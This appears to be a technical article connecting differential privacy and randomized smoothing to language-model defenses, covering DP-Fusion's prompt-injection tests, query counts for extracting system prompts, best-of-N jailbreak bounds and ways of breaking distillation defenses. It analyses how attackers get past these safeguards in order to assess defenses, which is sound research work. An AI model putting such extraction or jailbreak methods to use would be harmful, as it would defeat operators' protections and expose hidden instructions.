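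Earlier analyses certified much smaller radii from the same noise and measured probability. PixelDP's formulas give about 0.28 in this example. A bound based on Rényi divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, gives about 0.95, using the formula restated in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The classifier is equally robust in all three cases, and the certified radius grew because the proofs became tighter.

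A defender must also estimate p_A from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if every copy agrees, the defender can conclude only that p_A is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while classifying one with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

### The same radius from privacy theory

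Cohen and colleagues avoided differential privacy because it had given loose bounds. The bounds were loose because they described the noise with only two numbers, ε and δ. Dong and colleagues replace these numbers with a curve, called a trade-off function, and name the resulting guarantee f-differential privacy.

The curve again describes an attacker who guesses which of two neighboring inputs produced an output. For each false alarm rate a, f(a) is a lower limit on how often the attacker must miss a real difference. If f(a) = 1 − a, the attacker can do no better than guess at random. An (ε, δ) guarantee corresponds to a curve made of straight segments, while Gaussian noise gives the smooth curve

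G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ)

Here μ is the distance between the two inputs divided by σ. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 the noise hides almost nothing, since an attacker can keep both error rates to about 7%.

A classifier's verdict is itself a guess about which input it received. If a classifier usually said *refuse* on x and *allow* on x′, anyone could use its verdicts to tell the two inputs apart, and the trade-off function limits how well that can work. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, turn this into a general certificate. The leading class stays ahead for every neighbor if

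f(1 − p_A) ≥ 1 − f(p_B)

With the Gaussian curve, the left side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ) and the right side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ). The inequality holds when μ is at most half the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B). Multiplying half this gap by σ gives exactly Cohen and colleagues' radius. The curve for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 also certifies the 0.7 to 0.3 split that PixelDP's condition does not certify.

Rederiving a known formula would be of little use by itself, but privacy theory also covers procedures that look at the data several times and choose each step in light of the last. Lyu and colleagues used this to build a classifier with two steps. It looks at a very noisy version of the image to decide which regions matter, masks the rest, and then looks at the masked image with less noise. If the steps use noise of σ₁ and σ₂, the radius is the same as for a single look with

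σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

so choosing the mask from the image costs nothing in the certificate. The gain comes when the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount, because masking then reduces the total change that can get through. On test sets built to reward this, ordinary accuracy rose by 1 to 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points.

The curve is hard to calculate when a system combines different kinds of randomness. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses the smallest δ for each ε. These values contain the same information as the curve, and existing software can combine them numerically. The paper uses this method to certify small image classifiers against attackers who alter both the training data and the input.

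### Where the analogy stops

Differential privacy is meant to hide a contributor's data from whoever sees the output. In smoothing, the attacker wrote the input and already knows it. The defender averages many noisy runs to get a reliable answer, but the same averaging would expose a private input.

Averaging n independent views of an input shrinks the noise from σ to σ/√n, just as it did with the noisy replies about a confidential number. Suppose two images are 0.25 apart and σ = 0.5. One view gives μ = 0.5, which is reasonably private. Averaging 36 views gives μ = 3, and averaging 144 gives μ = 6, where an attacker could tell the images apart almost every time. A smoothing defense might use 100,000 views to issue a single certificate.

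The certificate still holds because it requires only the single noisy run to be private, not the vote. The run's privacy limits how far an edit can move the expected output, and the vote is only a way to measure that expected value. The vote can be very sensitive to an edit. If an edit lowers α from 0.55 to 0.45, as ε = 0.2 would permit, the chance that a vote over 1,000 copies comes out harmless falls from over 99.9% to under 0.1%.

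The defender's own draws use up no privacy budget, because the expected output is a fixed number for each input and drawing more copies only improves the estimate. In differential privacy, by contrast, every further answer about the same records reveals more about them, which is why the field needs composition theorems.

Estimation error remains, however, and an attacker can exploit it by repeatedly resubmitting the same input, even one well inside the certified radius.

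### From pixels to prompts

The mathematics linking smoothing and differential privacy is not limited to images. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) shows that privacy and robustness can have the same definition when both use Rényi divergence, and that neighbors can be any inputs within a chosen distance. For prompts, a natural distance is the number of tokens that differ, so that two prompts are neighbors if they differ in one token.

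A defender must then find noise that hides a change to one token, which is much harder than hiding a slight change in brightness. Suppose the defense keeps each token with some probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one from a vocabulary of 50,000. To reach ε = 0.5 per edit, the defense could keep only about one token in 77,000. If it kept 70% of the tokens, ε would be about 11.7 per edit, and the two-verdict bound would require the minority verdict's probability to be below about 0.0004%.

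Hiding tokens works better because the guarantee can then rely on δ instead of ε. If the defense hides an edited token with probability ρ, the model receives the same text with and without the edit with that probability. The edit can therefore raise the probability of any output by at most 1 − ρ, so the definition holds with ε = 0 and δ = 1 − ρ. PixelDP's condition then requires a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ). The proof of Certified Semantic Smoothing requires the same lead, but the paper's recommended setting can't reach it.

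With a valid certificate, a defender can check a prompt as it arrives, without knowing what the attacker started from. If the smoothed verdict is *allow* and changing up to five tokens would not alter it, the prompt can't be a refused request with five or fewer tokens changed.

Rewording is a more serious problem because it can change nearly every token of a request without changing its meaning. At ε = 0.5 per edit, PixelDP's condition requires odds of more than 22,000 to 1 for ten edits. Even the two-verdict bound requires the majority verdict to have a probability of 99.7% for ten edits, and for fifty edits the minority verdict would need a probability below one in 100 billion. Inserting even a single word shifts every later token by one place, so a defense that compares prompts position by position would count dozens of changes.

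A defender could instead define neighbors as prompts with the same meaning, and would then have to prove that the noise makes any two such prompts nearly indistinguishable. Random paraphrasing is meant to do this, but using a language model to write the paraphrases does not guarantee it.

A small edit can also change a prompt's meaning. "How do I kill a process?" is an ordinary question about computers, but replacing its last word with "person" makes it a different kind of request. A classifier should give these two prompts different verdicts, and if it does, neither verdict can be certified as robust to one edit. The number of changed tokens is a poor guide to whether the answer should change, whereas for images it is usually safe to assume that a tiny change shouldn't affect the answer.

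### DP-Fusion

In *DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), the defender marks a block of text, and two inputs are neighbors if they differ only in whether the block is present, regardless of how many edits that takes. The guarantee therefore limits the influence of the whole block, however long it is and however an attacker words it. The method is mainly meant to let a model rewrite documents without revealing the names and dates in them, but the marked block can also be a web page or document that the provider doesn't trust.

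To write each token, DP-Fusion follows these steps:

1. It runs the model on the full input and gets a set of probabilities for the next token.
2. It runs the model again with the marked text removed and gets a second, clean set.
3. It mixes the two sets, giving the full input as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture within a fixed divergence of the clean set.
4. It draws a token from the mixture and adds it to both runs.

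The measure is Rényi divergence of order 2, which for distributions P and Q is ln Σ P(i)² / Q(i), summed over all tokens i. DP-Fusion applies the limit in both directions. Suppose an injected instruction makes the model certain to write a token that would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance. A limit of 1 lets the mixture raise that chance only to about 0.13%, while a limit of 10 lets it reach about 15%. Once the token appears, the clean run also reads it and may continue in the same direction, so preventing the first few tokens matters most.

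Thareja and colleagues tested this on prompt injections. They paired each of 100 questions with each of ten injected instructions, hiding the instruction in one of the question's supporting passages, which gave 1,000 cases. Each instruction told the model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, to repeat a short phrase. In a separate experiment, they measured how well the model answered multiple-choice questions about court documents with private details marked, and how often an attacker could pick the right details from five candidates.

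| Divergence limit | Injected phrase repeated | Questions answered correctly | Private details guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked text removed | not tested | 34% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 37% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 60% | 46% |
| 10 | 12.8% | 85% | 56% |
| No defense | 51.2% | 98% | 63% |

The phrase also never appeared at limits of 0.001 and 1. Without the defense, the ten injections had an average success rate of 51.2%, and only the most effective one reached the rate of at least 90% given in the paper's main text.

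The test counted an attack as successful only if the model repeated the phrase word for word. A model that paraphrased it or followed the injected instruction in some other way would have counted as safe. Repeating a short phrase is also a much simpler goal than producing useful harmful content, so the zeros are weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

A strict limit has nearly the same effect as deleting the marked text, and deletion stops an injection with less computation. At a limit of 0.01, the model answered only 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% when the private details were missing. A limit of 5 looks more useful, since it stopped almost all the injections and let the model answer 60% of the questions. But the two columns come from different experiments, and the injection test didn't measure how well the model answered.

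The method also can't help when the user writes the jailbreak. The provider would have to mark the user's own prompt, and the clean run would then have no request to answer.

The formal guarantee weakens with the length of the answer, because every token reveals a little more about the marked text. With one marked block and an answer of T tokens, the theorem gives

ε = 2 × limit × T + ln(1/δ)

Thareja and colleagues set δ to 0.001 and allowed up to 900 tokens. At a limit of 0.01, ε is then about 25, so the marked text could change the probability of an answer by a factor of tens of billions. At a limit of 1, ε passes 200 after only 100 tokens, which is effectively no guarantee, yet the injected phrase never appeared at that setting. The bound for the whole answer therefore doesn't explain the protection in the test, which came from the limit on each token. That bound also covers only one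 answer, so if an attacker asks about the same marked text again, T has to include the tokens of both answers.

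## How does privacy loss add up over many queries?

An attacker who wants to learn hidden text, such as a private document or a model's system prompt (the operator's instructions), can combine many answers about it. If each answer is differentially private, composition theorems bound how much all the answers together can reveal. The answers can come from different services, since organizations that hold data on the same people don't need to coordinate for the bounds to apply (Steinke, 2022, *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*).

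### Basic composition

Under the simplest theorem, the losses add up. If N answers are each (ε, δ)-differentially private, then together they are (Nε, Nδ)-differentially private. For 1,000 queries with ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is 100. When δ = 0 and the answers are independent, the theorem follows from multiplying probabilities. Changing one record changes the probability of each answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The probability of the whole series is the product of these probabilities, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(Nε).

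Privacy loss reaches that total only in an extremely unlikely series of answers. Suppose a service uses randomized response to answer the same yes-or-no question about one person's record 1,000 times. Each answer is true with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% when ε = 0.1. A true answer multiplies the attacker's odds on the truth by e^0.1, and a false one divides them by the same factor. The odds grow by a factor of e^100 only if all 1,000 answers are true, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10^280. If the defender accepts a small added probability δ′ that the bound fails, they can ignore such series when calculating the total, which then falls sharply.

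### Advanced and exact composition

The logarithm of the evidence factor is the *privacy loss*. In the example, each true answer adds 0.1 to the loss and each false one subtracts 0.1. True answers are only slightly more common, so the average loss per answer is just 0.005. Steinke proves a similar limit for any procedure with δ = 0: the loss from one answer averages at most ½ε², and its variance is at most ε². The total loss over N independent answers therefore behaves like a bell curve with its center at ½Nε² or below and a standard deviation of at most ε√N. This leads to the bound

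ε_total = ½Nε² + ε √(2N ln(1/δ′))

The second term grows with the square root of N and dominates at first. Most answers cancel each other out, and what remains is mostly luck, like the gap between heads and tails after many coin tosses. But the answers also lean slightly toward the truth, and this bias grows in proportion to N, so it eventually exceeds the random part. With ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are equal at about 11,000 queries.

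The better-known advanced composition theorem, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, has a larger first term, Nε(e^ε − 1). For 1,000 queries with ε = 0.1 and δ′ at one in a million, its two terms are 10.5 and 16.6, for a total of about 27. The table compares the bounds for the same ε and δ′.

| Queries (N) | Basic composition | Advanced composition (2010) | Steinke's version |
|---|---|---|---|
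| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 | 103 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,218 | 666 |

Basic composition gives a lower total than advanced composition for up to about 30 queries. In Steinke's version of advanced composition, going from 100 queries to 1,000 multiplies the total by 3.8, close to the square root of ten, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies it by 6.5.

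Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact answer. For N answers with δ = 0, the combined guarantee is ((N − 2i)ε, δ_i) for every whole number i from 0 to N/2, where

δ_i = Σ C(N, l) (e^((N−l)ε) − e^((N−2i+l)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^N, summed over l from 0 to i − 1

These are the smallest values that hold for every procedure. The worst case is randomized response, where l is the number of false answers. In the worked example, i = 403 gives a total ε of 19.4 with a δ of about 0.9 in a million, so the 2010 theorem overstates the loss by about 40%.

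The exact total privacy loss is harder to compute when queries have different values of ε. Das and Mishra (2024), in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*, report that the general problem is #P-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast exact method. Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026), in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, solve the case of two values, which arises when an operator increases the noise partway through because more queries arrived than expected.

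The δ values of the answers add up without any cancellation. If each of 1,000 answers has a δ of one in a million, the total δ is about one in a thousand, plus δ′.

### What a total of 27 means

A total ε still limits how well an attacker can guess which of two neighboring inputs produced the answers. When false alarms and misses are equally common and δ is negligible, Kairouz and colleagues' result puts each error rate at no less than

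1 / (1 + e^ε)

When an attacker guesses which of two equally likely inputs was used, their minimum chance of error under the guarantee is about 47% for ε = 0.1, 27% for ε = 1, 4.7% for ε = 3 and 0.7% for ε = 5. At ε = 27 it is about two in a trillion, so the guarantee gives practically no protection. Reducing the total ε from 100 to 27 is a real mathematical improvement, but either total allows an attacker to be practically certain which input was used.

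The attacker may still do much worse than the bound allows. In the randomized-response example, the attacker's best strategy is to go with the majority of the 1,000 answers, which is right about 94% of the time. The exact total of 19.4 covers rare runs in which the answers are unusually revealing. In a typical run, the privacy loss is about 5, so the answers favor the truth by about 150 to 1. That is still very poor privacy, even though each single answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

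### Choosing each question after seeing the last answer

The bounds also hold for an attacker who adapts to earlier answers. Kairouz and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker uses those answers to choose each new pair of neighboring databases, a question, and a differentially private procedure for answering it. One hidden coin toss determines whether every answer comes from the first database in its pair or every answer comes from the second, and the attacker tries to work out which. Each procedure must use fresh, independent randomness and meet its ε regardless of what came before.

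Choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't raise the worst-case total privacy loss, because the bound is calculated as if every answer reveals as much as its ε allows. An attacker can reach that total with a fixed list of questions if the defense uses randomized response to answer each one. In practice, most questions reveal less than the maximum, and an adaptive attacker can look for those that reveal the most. A defender who measures leakage with a fixed list of questions may therefore underestimate what an adaptive attacker can learn.

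### Gaussian noise and averaging

The arithmetic is simpler for Gaussian noise, where μ is the gap between two possible hidden values in standard deviations of the noise. Dong and colleagues show that the combined μ of several answers is the square root of the sum of their squares, so N equal answers give

μ_total = μ √N

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) notes that no smaller total would hold for every adaptive series of such answers. The attacker's best *distinguishing advantage*, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, is 2Φ(μ_total / 2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. The table starts from μ = 0.1. Its last column applies when the two hidden values were equally likely at the start.

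| Queries (N) | Total μ | Best distinguishing advantage | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.0% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 12.6% | 56.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 38% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 89% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 10 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

Privacy loss adds up because an attacker can average out the noise over many replies. Suppose a confidential number is either 50 or 51, and each reply adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. With one reply, an attacker can do little better than guess. The average of 1,000 replies has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the halfway point of 50.5 lies 1.58 standard deviations from the true value. An attacker who picks whichever number is closer to the average is right 94% of the time, and no other way of combining the replies does better.

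Randomized response gave the same 94% after 1,000 queries, even though it answers only yes or no. Dong and colleagues prove that when many procedures each reveal very little, their combined privacy approaches the Gaussian curve, even if none uses Gaussian noise. Here the Gaussian rule gives a total ε of about 19.4 at a δ of one in a million, which matches the exact result for randomized response.

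A defender who expects N queries can keep the total privacy loss at μ by making the noise √N times larger, or about 32 times larger for 1,000 queries. An attacker who averages all the replies then learns only as much as they would have from one reply with the original noise. But honest users who ask only once also get an answer with 32 times the noise.

### Averaging attacks on language models

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect of averaging on AI agents that handle private numbers over several conversation turns. When the defense drew fresh noise for every answer, the attacker's error in reconstructing the numbers fell steadily as queries increased, at every privacy level tested. After 16 extra queries, the attacker's estimates were four to five times as accurate as against a method that reused its noise. Plain averaging of the 17 noisy observations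 the attacker had by then would give an estimate about √17 ≈ 4.1 times as accurate as a single observation.

The paper's own defense, RootGuard, adds noise to each underlying value once and then reuses the noisy value, so the formal guarantee stays the same however many questions follow. RootGuard ties the noise to the secret itself, so an attacker can't get new noise by rewording the question, as they could if the seed depended on the prompt.

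Other systems let the loss accumulate but count it more carefully. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model looks up documents to answer each question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, say that earlier private versions covered only a single query. One of their methods tracks the loss separately for each document, so a document's loss depends on how often the system retrieves it and not on the total number of queries. Their methods handle hundreds of queries at a total ε of about 10. By the error-rate formula, this would still allow an attacker to be wrong only once in about 22,000 guesses. The formal guarantee is therefore weak, though actual attacks may be far less accurate.

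The loss also adds up over the tokens of a single answer, as it does in DP-Fusion. If every token had ε = 0.1, one answer of 1,000 tokens would reach the totals in the worked example. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) tracks this total, but one version of its accounting leaves out tokens considered low-risk, which get no extra noise, so the resulting figure doesn't bound what the whole answer reveals.

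### Bits leaked per query

Many deployed models have no formal bound on privacy loss that could be added up over queries. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) instead estimate how much information an attacker gets from each reply. T stands for what the attacker wants to know, and Z for everything that one query reveals. The *mutual information* I(Z; T) is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities.

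Their main theorem gives a minimum number of queries for an attacker who accepts an error probability of η (which the paper calls ε):

N ≥ log₂(1/η) / I(Z; T)

This isn't true in general. If T is the answer to a yes-or-no question and the model reveals it without noise, I(Z; T) can be one bit, and a single query settles the question with no chance of error. The formula would demand 20 queries for an error probability of one in a million. The paper also derives a bound for a secret with K equally likely values, which is sound when the replies are independent given the secret:

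N ≥ ((1 − η) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z; T)

A random 12-digit number has 10^12 possible values, or about 40 bits. To learn it with at most a 1% chance of error, an attacker needs at least 385 queries if each one leaks 0.1 bits, or at least 77 if each leaks 0.5 bits.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini (listed as GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tried to extract system prompts, recover articles they had made a model unlearn, and jailbreak the models. For the first two tasks, an attack succeeded if the recovered text was at least 80% similar to the original on a standard measure of overlap. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

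The number of queries an attack needed depended heavily on what the attacker could see. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who saw logits, the scores from which the software computes token probabilities, needed about 100, and those who saw the model's written reasoning needed a few dozen. Logits help because a single reply then gives attackers probabilities that they would otherwise have to estimate from many samples.

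Getting more information per query mainly helped attacks that adapted to the replies. For these attacks, doubling the measured information per query roughly halved the number of queries needed. An exact inverse relationship has a slope of −1 on a chart with logarithmic axes, and the seven models had average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only paraphrased prepared requests needed far more queries, and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so the extra information helped them little.

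The evidence is more convincing for hidden text than for jailbreaks, where the attacker wants to cause a harmful answer rather than infer a secret. With jailbreaks, an inverse relationship could arise even if the attacker learned nothing. A prompt that succeeds more often needs fewer attempts, and as long as successes are rare, a higher success rate also makes the outcome less predictable, so a reply can carry more information about it.

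Mutual information also differs from differential privacy because it is an average. A service that prints the 12-digit number on a random one in 10,000 queries, and otherwise reveals nothing, leaks only 0.004 bits per query. By the sound version of the bound, an attacker needs at least 9,600 queries to be 99% sure of getting the number. Yet one attacker in 10,000 gets the whole number on the first try. That chance counts as a δ of about one in 10,000 under differential privacy, however small the average leak is. Steinke warns that such average measures aren't sensitive enough to rare but serious failures.

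Mutual information also depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. Someone who has narrowed the number down to two candidates needs only one more bit to identify it. A differential privacy guarantee, by contrast, holds whatever the attacker already knows.

### A defense that resampling barely weakened

Collecting more answers to the same question isn't always the best use of an attacker's queries. In *distillation*, someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Antidistillation sampling defends against this by changing the teacher's token probabilities so that its answers remain useful to readers but make poor training data. At moderate settings, the defense lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%.

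Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, repeated the test with 5,231 school math problems and the original limit of one query per problem on average. They first deleted repeated passages from the teacher's answers, which takes no further queries, and this alone recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. Asking the teacher again when it got a problem wrong, up to three more times, added little, and under the fixed query limit each repeat meant leaving out another problem.

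Post-processing can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee, but antidistillation sampling has no such guarantee. Its changes left visible flaws in the text, which the attacker could remove without averaging outputs.

Extra queries did help when the attacker didn't have to skip other problems to make them. With at least twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings tested. Libon and colleagues consider this many queries realistic because honest users also have to ask again when the defense makes the teacher answer wrongly. They calculated how many queries an honest user would need for a correct answer and gave the attacker the same number. At the stronger settings, where honest users have to retry most, the student recovered nearly all of its accuracy with that many queries.

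The student also did better when the attacker could write the beginning of the model's answer, as some services allow. Supplying one ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points at every query budget. With that word and the larger budgets, the student recovered almost fully at all five settings.

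## Does privacy composition predict best-of-N jailbreak risk?

Composition theorems bound what an attacker can learn from all N answers together, but a best-of-N attacker needs only one harmful answer. Differential privacy can also bound this attacker's chance of success, and the bound is much tighter if we apply the definition to each attempt separately instead of composing the privacy losses of all the attempts.

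### Two bounds from one guarantee

Take a reference prompt, such as a plainly worded harmful request that the model almost always refuses. Let p₀ be the chance that the defended system gives it a harmful answer. Suppose the system is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and every prompt the attacker may send is a neighbor of the reference prompt. Applied to the set of harmful answers, the definition limits the success probability of one attempt to

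q = e^ε p₀ + δ

By the union bound, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most Nq. If the limit q holds on every attempt regardless of what came before, we can replace Nq with the slightly tighter per-attempt bound:

P(success within N attempts) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^N

We can also treat the N answers as one long output. By basic composition, this output is (Nε, Nδ)-differentially private. Someone who sent the reference prompt N times would get at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)^N, so the attacker's chance is at most

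e^(Nε) × (1 − (1 − p₀)^N) + Nδ

Both bounds are correct and easy to derive. The table compares them for p₀ = one in a million, ε = 1 and δ = 0.

| Attempts (N) | Per-attempt bound | Composition bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 22% |
| 11 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 12 | 0.003% | no limit |
| 1,000 | 0.27% | no limit |
| 100,000 | 24% | no limit |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | no limit |

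The composition bound exceeds 100% from the twelfth attempt onward. The exact composition theorem of Kairouz and colleagues is only slightly tighter and still allows a 91% chance of success within 30 attempts, compared with 0.008% under the per-attempt bound.

The composition bound is loose here because it covers every possible event, including the rare series in which all N answers become more likely by the full factor e^ε. A successful attack usually contains one harmful answer and N − 1 harmless ones. Harmless answers already have 99.9999% of the probability on the reference prompt, so their combined probability can barely rise. The factor e^ε therefore matters only for the harmful answer, but composition applies it to all N answers. Composition is the right tool when an attacker wants to recover hidden text, because small shifts in all the answers can help with that.

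The per-attempt bound is a ceiling for one request, so it doesn't predict the shape of measured best-of-N curves, which average over many.

### Attackers who learn from each answer

An attacker who reads each answer before writing the next prompt makes the attempts depend on one another. If the defense draws fresh noise every time, any permitted prompt still succeeds with probability at most q, whatever happened before it, because the new noise is independent of the past. Each further attempt therefore multiplies the chance of having had no success by at least 1 − q, so after N attempts that chance is at least (1 − q)^N. This bound comes from multiplying conditional probabilities, so the attempts don't need to be independent. It also holds no matter when the attacker stops, as long as they make at most N attempts.

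The bound can fail if the defense depends on a secret that stays the same between attempts. For example, a defense might secretly pick one of 2^20 wordings, about a million, and give a harmful answer only to that one. Before the first query, each wording has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of working, so the single-query guarantee looks excellent. An attacker who blindly tries different wordings succeeds within N attempts with probability N / 2^20, exactly as the union bound allows.

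Now suppose that each refusal also reveals one binary digit of the secret. To someone who sees only one answer, that digit looks random whatever the prompt was, so the single-query guarantee is almost unchanged. But after 20 refusals the attacker knows the secret, and the next attempt is certain to succeed. The union bound would have given a 0.002% chance of success within 21 attempts. A smoothing defense that reuses its noise has the same weakness if its answers help an attacker work out the noise.

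### Are the assumptions realistic?

Assuming that attackers stay among the neighbors is a strong assumption, because they can send any prompt. If neighbors differ in one token and ε is 1 per token, group privacy raises the limit on a single attempt's success probability to e^k p₀ after k edits. With p₀ at one in a million, the limit is 44% after 13 edits and more than 100% after 14, so rewording one sentence can be enough to make the guarantee meaningless.

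A broader definition of neighbors is hard to write down. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that language has no universal unit of sensitive information and no obvious measure of similarity between prompts. It also notes that differential privacy doesn't hide information that all neighboring prompts share. A similar problem arises with jailbreaks, because the definition limits only how much a model's outputs differ between neighboring prompts. A model that answered everything harmfully would satisfy it with ε = 0, so the bound is useful only when p₀ is low.

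DP-Fusion meets the neighbor assumption, since its reference input is the text without the marked block, but the resulting bound is still weak. At the strict divergence limit of 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has an ε of about 8.9, with the δ of 0.001 that Thareja and colleagues chose. If p₀ is one in a million, q is about 0.8%, and the bound on the chance of success within 1,000 attempts is above 99.9%. Even with ε = 0, that δ alone would allow a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. For the bound to be useful against N attempts, δ has to be far below 1/N.

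The defender also has to know p₀. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million, a tester needs about three million answers to the reference prompt, all harmless. The judge would have to be extremely accurate, since even one false alarm per 100,000 harmless answers is ten times the rate being tested. Small samples give much weaker bounds. *Lumos* (2025) certifies bounds for ten prompts on two small open models, using 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks per prompt. The best bound guarantees a safe answer 79% of the time, which allows a harm rate of up to 21%, about 200,000 times one in a million.

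Better estimators need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some requests produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. The paper uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a version of the model steered toward harm, then corrects for how much more often that version produces them than the original does. It needed 5% as many samples as plain counting. The same reduction from three million answers would still leave 150,000 per prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. Its method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, each requiring a higher score than the last, and multiplies their conditional probabilities.

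However, a defender needs a guaranteed upper limit on p₀, not just an estimate. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the branches of a model's possible answers that look most likely to turn harmful, mainly to compute proven *lower* limits on the probability of harm, even when it is tiny. A lower limit can refute a claim that p₀ is as low as one in a million, but it can't confirm it.

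A small ε also makes the system less useful. Suppose ten neighbors of the reference prompt each have a different correct answer, and the system answers each neighbor correctly with probability a. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, each of those answers must then have a probability of at least a/e on the reference prompt. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a is at most e/10, or about 27%. With 100 such neighbors, a is at most about 2.7%.

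The jailbreak bound doesn't require a condition this strict. It uses the definition of differential privacy only for harmful outputs, and only in one direction. Any defense that kept the chance of a harmful answer below q for every permitted prompt would give the same protection over N attempts, and its harmless answers could vary as much as users needed. A majority vote with enough copies can do this for prompts on which a single noisy copy is usually safe. Differential privacy is another way to prove such a limit, but it also restricts how much harmless answers can vary.

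### Private selection

Researchers who train models on confidential data also face a best-of-N problem. They train several versions with different settings, such as the learning rate, and publish only the one that scores best. Each training run may be ε-differentially private, but the choice of which version to publish depends on all of them.

Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, show that publishing the best of a fixed number K of runs can incur a privacy loss of the full Kε. In a simple example based on randomized response, each run scores low with probability 47.5% on one database and 52.5% on its neighbor, which corresponds to ε = 0.1, and otherwise scores high. A fallback model with a middling score is published only if all K runs score low. The probability of publishing the fallback therefore differs between the two databases by a factor of e^(0.1K),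 or about 22,000 for 100 runs.

Making the number of runs random removes most of this cost. After each run, Liu and Talwar's procedure stops with probability γ and publishes the best result so far, so it makes 1/γ runs on average. For a particular result, let a be the chance that one run produces it, b the chance that a run produces something strictly better, and c the chance that a run produces something at least as good. Adding up over all possible numbers of runs, the chance of publishing that result is

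γa / ([γ + (1 − γ)b] × [γ + (1 − γ)c])

Between neighboring databases, a, b and c each change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε). The privacy bound is therefore 3ε whether the procedure makes ten runs on average or ten thousand. A mediocre best result reveals less when the number of runs is random and hidden, because the procedure may have stopped early. If the number were fixed, the same result would show that all of those runs failed to beat it.

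Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, extend this to other ways of drawing the number of runs. For one family of distributions, the privacy bound is (2 + η)ε, where η is a parameter above −1. Setting η = 1 gives Liu and Talwar's result, and η = 0, the logarithmic distribution, gives 2ε. A smaller η lowers the bound but makes very short searches more common. With γ = 1%, the logarithmic distribution averages about 21 runs but stops after one run 21% of the time. *Differentially Private Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2026) uses a later variant that draws a binomial number of runs for each candidate and has a bound slightly above 2ε. Liu and Talwar argue that some doubling is unavoidable if the selection is to be reliably good.

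These privacy losses are worst cases. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an example in which the general bound is nearly exact. But they proved a smaller loss for the standard method of private training, which adds Gaussian noise to each update. When they attacked the tuning process under their most realistic assumptions, it leaked hardly more than a single training run.

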